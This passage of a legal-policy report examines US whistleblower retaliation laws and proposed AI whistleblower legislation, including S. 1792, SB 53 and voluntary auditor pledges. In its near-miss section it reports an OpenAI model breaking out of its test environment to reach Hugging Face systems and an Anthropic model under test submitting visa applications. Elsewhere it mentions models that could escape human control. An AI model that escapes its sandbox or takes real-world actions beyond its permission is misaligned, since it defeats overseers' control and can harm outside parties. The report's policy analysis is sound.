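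The department can argue that Congress created these rights and may choose who enforces them. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1977, when it let an agency impose fines under the workplace safety law without a jury, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. But the 1977 case was between the government and an employer, while a retaliation hearing is usually between a worker and an employer, without OSHA. That makes the hearing look more like a private lawsuit, so the 1977 decision offers less support for holding it without a jury.

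In July 2025, the Third Circuit held that the Labor Department could not use its own judges to pursue a New Jersey farm for back wages and penalties in a case about foreign seasonal workers. The court covers only New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and the claims rested on promises the farm made to its workers under a visa program. Employers there could still cite the ruling to challenge the department's use of its own judges in whistleblower cases, which can also involve money owed to workers.

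If courts extended these rulings to retaliation cases, the effect would depend on the statute. Section 11(c) would hardly change, because the government already has to sue in federal court. Nuclear, rail and trucking workers could still use the kick-out to take their cases to federal court, although they would need the money or a lawyer to do so. Aviation workers would be worst off, because AIR21 gives them no route to a jury. If the department's judges could not hear their cases, they could not enforce their right against retaliation until Congress changed the law.

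## What these regimes offer for AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for people who build artificial intelligence. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They wrote that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated" (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*). In effect, they wanted to report hazards in an industry with few rules.

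*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, or else lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. The company apologized and promised not to enforce the agreements.

Some existing laws help AI whistleblowers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the research group Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), explains that California, home to most leading developers, protects employees who report a violation of any law, and that Illinois also protects reports of serious dangers to the public. In July 2024, OpenAI employees relied on securities law, arguing that a company that breaks its public safety promises misleads its investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument would not apply to a company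 that made no such promises.

Bullock and Arnold, writing for the same institute, imagine a company whose safety tests show that a new model will carry out devastating cyberattacks if users get around its restrictions. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to defeat, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model. The company may not have broken any law, so an evaluator who reported the results to the government and lost her job might have no remedy.

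### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the main federal proposal, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025, with cosponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability," meaning a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. It also covers reports of an "AI violation," meaning a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to national security, public health or public safety.

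Most of the bill has precedents. The federal employees' whistleblower law already uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger," but doesn't apply it to national security. The bill adopts the complaint procedure and two-step test of proof from AIR21, the aviation law, by citing the relevant section. Like the rail law, it has a kick-out, but after 180 days instead of 210. It expressly grants a jury trial, a right that Walter Tamosaitis had to establish in court under the nuclear law. Its double back pay follows the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial law.

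By citing AIR21, the bill also adopts its weaknesses. The bill sets no deadline for complaining to the Labor Department, so AIR21's 90 days would presumably apply. Workers would have up to six years to sue, but only if they had first complained to the department on time. The bill would also adopt AIR21's enforcement clause, which may not let courts enforce preliminary reinstatement. Congress could fix both problems by setting a 180-day filing limit and copying the trucking law's enforcement clause.

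Both bills were still pending in September 2026, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, which supports them. The Senate's health and labor committee has jurisdiction over S. 1792, and 22 groups have written to its chairman in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Any version that does not pass will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

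### Reports of danger

The rail law's hazard clause protects workers who report a hazard even if no rule was broken. An inspector can often check a railroad hazard such as a loose bolt. AI workers need such a clause more because they have fewer rules to cite, but their evidence is often harder to interpret. Two evaluators may agree on what a model did in a test and disagree about what it would do with millions of users.

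Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative harms. Unlike the evaluator in their example, who has test results, a colleague who expects next year's models to escape human control may have only an argument, however good. Sayidali and colleagues answer that courts have applied the "substantial and specific" standard for decades without requiring that a catastrophe happen first.

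The word "failure" may be a bigger problem. The rail law protects a report of a hazardous condition, but this part of the bill protects information about a failure to respond to one. An evaluator who is the first to tell her manager about a dangerous result is not reporting a failure, because nobody has had a chance to respond. If the company then fired her, it could argue that this part of the bill did not cover her report. A court might reject that argument, but Congress could prevent it by protecting reports of the danger itself.

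The security clause is broader because it covers any lapse that "could potentially" allow theft. An engineer who reports that a model is poorly secured would therefore have clearer protection than one who reports that it is dangerous.

In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin wants the bill to also cover a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols. Aviation law already comes close to this, since skipping a step in an FAA-accepted manual counts as a violation. Luskin's proposal would give AI workers specific commitments to cite, although companies might respond by writing vaguer ones.

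### Internal reports and outside testers

Protecting internal reports made sense at nuclear plants because the employer could usually repair a bad weld before the government could order it to. The same is true of AI developers, which can retrain a model or delay its release. The bill protects reports to supervisors and to anyone else at the company with authority to deal with the problem.

Unlike the food and consumer-product laws, the bill does not expressly protect reports that employees make as part of their duties. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends adding this protection because safety researchers and evaluators raise concerns as routine work. The bill also has no clause on refusing work. An engineer told to release a dangerous model within the hour could report it, but the bill would not clearly protect her if she refused.

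The nuclear law covers the contractors of reactor owners, so a worker paid by a subcontractor is still protected. AI developers also rely on outsiders, many of them unpaid. The bill covers independent contractors but defines an employer as someone who pays for the work. Sayidali and colleagues warn that this leaves out academics and volunteers who test models, and a developer can cut off their access if it dislikes what they find.

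A testing firm may similarly have no claim if a developer cancels its contract after an unfavorable report, because the bill protects "individuals." Ganz and Koch recommend the word "persons," which in federal law normally includes companies.

### Proof, delay and contracts

The contributing-factor test works as well for AI companies as for other employers, because they too know their own motives best. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the test, if she showed that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

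The timing of a punishment would be weaker evidence of retaliation if an evaluator raises concerns every week. Ganz and Koch would presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report. That would help such an evaluator, but the presumption would never end for her, and employers could fairly object that they would be presumed to have retaliated even when a dismissal was routine.

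The bill applies AIR21's burdens of proof to complaints at the Labor Department but does not repeat them for lawsuits. The railroad CSX argued that a similar gap meant workers who go to court should face a harder test. It lost, but AI companies could try the argument again unless Congress explicitly applies the same burdens to lawsuits.

The kick-out is useful only to workers who can find a lawyer. AI engineers should find one more easily than most, since double back pay on a high salary makes a case worth taking. The kick-out would also let workers continue to seek a remedy if courts stopped the Labor Department's judges from hearing these cases.

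Much of that pay is equity, however, and employees at a private company often depend on the employer for a chance to sell it. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data showing median pay of about $557,000 for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. A company could punish a former employee by taking back shares. Sayidali and colleagues think the bill leaves it unclear whether this counts as retaliation, and they propose adding a sentence that says it does. Ganz and Koch also want foreign workers whose visas depend on their jobs to get temporary permission to stay in the country.

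The pipeline law bars employers from enforcing clauses, signed in advance, that send whistleblower disputes to private arbitration, since these would undermine the right to go to court. The AI bill would do the same, and would also prevent employers from using any contract to waive the rights it creates. This would address the OpenAI exit agreements, but only for someone willing to risk a lawsuit. Under securities law, the government can penalize a company for imposing an agreement that would silence whistleblowers, even if nobody obeys it. Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI, but it would need an agency to enforce it.

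The main business objection concerns trade secrets. LawAI accepts that an overly broad law could let a developer obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. The bill therefore protects only reports made within the company or to the government, not to the press. Wilson and colleagues add that a 2016 law already gives people immunity when they disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence.

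But that immunity covers only disclosures made to report or investigate a "suspected violation of law." The evaluator who gives officials confidential test results about a danger that breaks no law may not qualify. Since the bill protects only "lawful" acts, her employer could argue that the bill doesn't protect her either. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity for every protected disclosure, which would solve this.

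### A regulator that can act

Retaliation law did little at Millstone until the NRC used its licensing powers. The NRC also had inspectors at the plant and engineers who could assess a fuel pool. Ganz and Koch think that having an agency with technical expertise and the power to act is as important as whistleblower protection.

The United States has no comparable licensing system for AI models, but the government has restricted them in other ways. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and called on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. Export controls can block a product, but they are a poor way to fix a workplace where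 people are afraid to speak up.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audits and reports would give officials a way to check a whistleblower's claims.

### Concerns programs and auditors

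Millstone's concerns program became credible only after the company rebuilt it and an outside firm surveyed workers about whether they trusted it. AI developers can create such a program without a new law. Ganz and Koch recommend an anonymous channel controlled by the board rather than by executives or company lawyers, with monthly updates to the person who reported. Employees may still not trust it. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences", not dismissal, for using official channels. Employees are likely to give that kind of answer only to someone outside management.

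Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum internal standards for controlling their models by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

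The overseer at Millstone had a stronger position, because the NRC approved it, received its reports directly and kept the reactors shut until satisfied. Its contract also barred it from other work for the company for a year afterward. The published AI deadlines do not require government approval of the auditors or a similar bar on later work, so an auditor hoping for a renewed contract has a reason to be lenient.

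The two also have different jobs, since the Millstone overseer judged whether employees could raise concerns, while the AI auditors are to monitor models. An auditor could find every test in order without learning that staff had stopped reporting bad results. The companies could reduce this gap by letting auditors interview employees in confidence and send their findings to the government. They do have the advantage of starting earlier than Northeast Utilities, which got its overseer only after years of retaliation.

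### Near misses

NASA's reporting system works because NASA cannot punish pilots, the FAA waives penalties for many honest mistakes, and a warning from one crew helps others who fly the same routes. The last condition holds for AI, since several companies build similar systems and could learn from each other's failures. Sayidali and colleagues report that in 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during cybersecurity tests and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

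The other conditions are mostly missing. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In response, the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Denmark also made aviation reports compulsory, but it promised immunity to the people who filed them. An engineer who misconfigured a test has little reason to report it to a body that stresses blame.

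A neutral collector would also struggle to hide who reported. Thousands of pilots fly similar airplanes, but few companies train the most advanced models, so a description of an unusual failure might identify the team.

The comparison below covers each feature in turn.

| Feature | What made it work | Do AI developers have the same condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard reports | Rail: no broken rule needed, and inspectors can examine the hazard | Partly. The need is greater, but dangers are harder to verify |
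| Internal reports | Nuclear: the employer can fix the fault fastest | Yes |
| Cover for contractors | Nuclear: contractors' workers are paid staff | Partly. Many outside testers are unpaid |
| Contributing-factor test | All industries: the employer knows its own motives | Yes |
| Kick-out | Rail: workers with strong cases can find lawyers | Yes, and high pay helps |
| Ban on forced arbitration | Pipelines: it keeps the route to court open | Yes, but secrecy agreements deter people earlier |
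| Regulator with technical staff and licenses | Nuclear: the NRC can keep a reactor shut | No licensing system |
| Concerns program | Millstone: outsiders checked whether workers trusted it | Partly. Companies can create one, but outside checks are missing |
| Outside overseer | Millstone: the NRC approved it and received its reports | Partly. Six companies are hiring auditors voluntarily |
| No-penalty near-miss reports | Aviation: NASA cannot punish pilots, and many crews benefit | Partly. Companies could share lessons, but lack a neutral collector |

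### One industry at a time

California acted first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. According to Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared it with the federal bill, it covers employees of the most advanced developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report breaches of the act itself, or a danger that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also occur in one of a few listed ways, such as a model's escape from human control. Bullock and Arnold's evaluator, whose model could do tens of millions of dollars in damage, might not qualify. The federal bill would cover her, and it would also cover contractors. But unlike the federal bill, SB 53 gives workers some rules to cite.

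Industry opposition has been mild. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial pushback against the federal bill by mid-2025 and noted that Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who is generally skeptical of regulation, had reacted favorably to SB 53. The federal bill could still provoke objections because it applies to any employer whose use of AI creates a danger, not just to AI developers.

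That reach produces odd results alongside the older laws. Suppose one engineer at an aircraft manufacturer reports that an AI inspection tool misses cracks, another reports that a bracket will crack after ten years, and neither can name a broken rule. The AI bill could protect the first engineer if managers ignored the danger, but the second would still have only AIR21, which protects reports of violations.

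Wilson and colleagues describe current protections for AI workers as patchy. A law covering only the AI industry would leave gaps in other industries. It would not help a technician at a private test reactor with no NRC license or federal contract, for example. LawAI points to a broader model in Illinois law, which protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. A federal version would cover both aircraft engineers and the reactor technician.

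Employers would object that a law covering every industry would turn ordinary technical disagreements into possible lawsuits. The words "substantial and specific" would exclude some of these disagreements, and courts already have experience applying that standard to federal employees. An AI law is probably easier to pass, since it affects fewer employers and already has sponsors in both parties, but Congress would have to pass another law for the next new industry.
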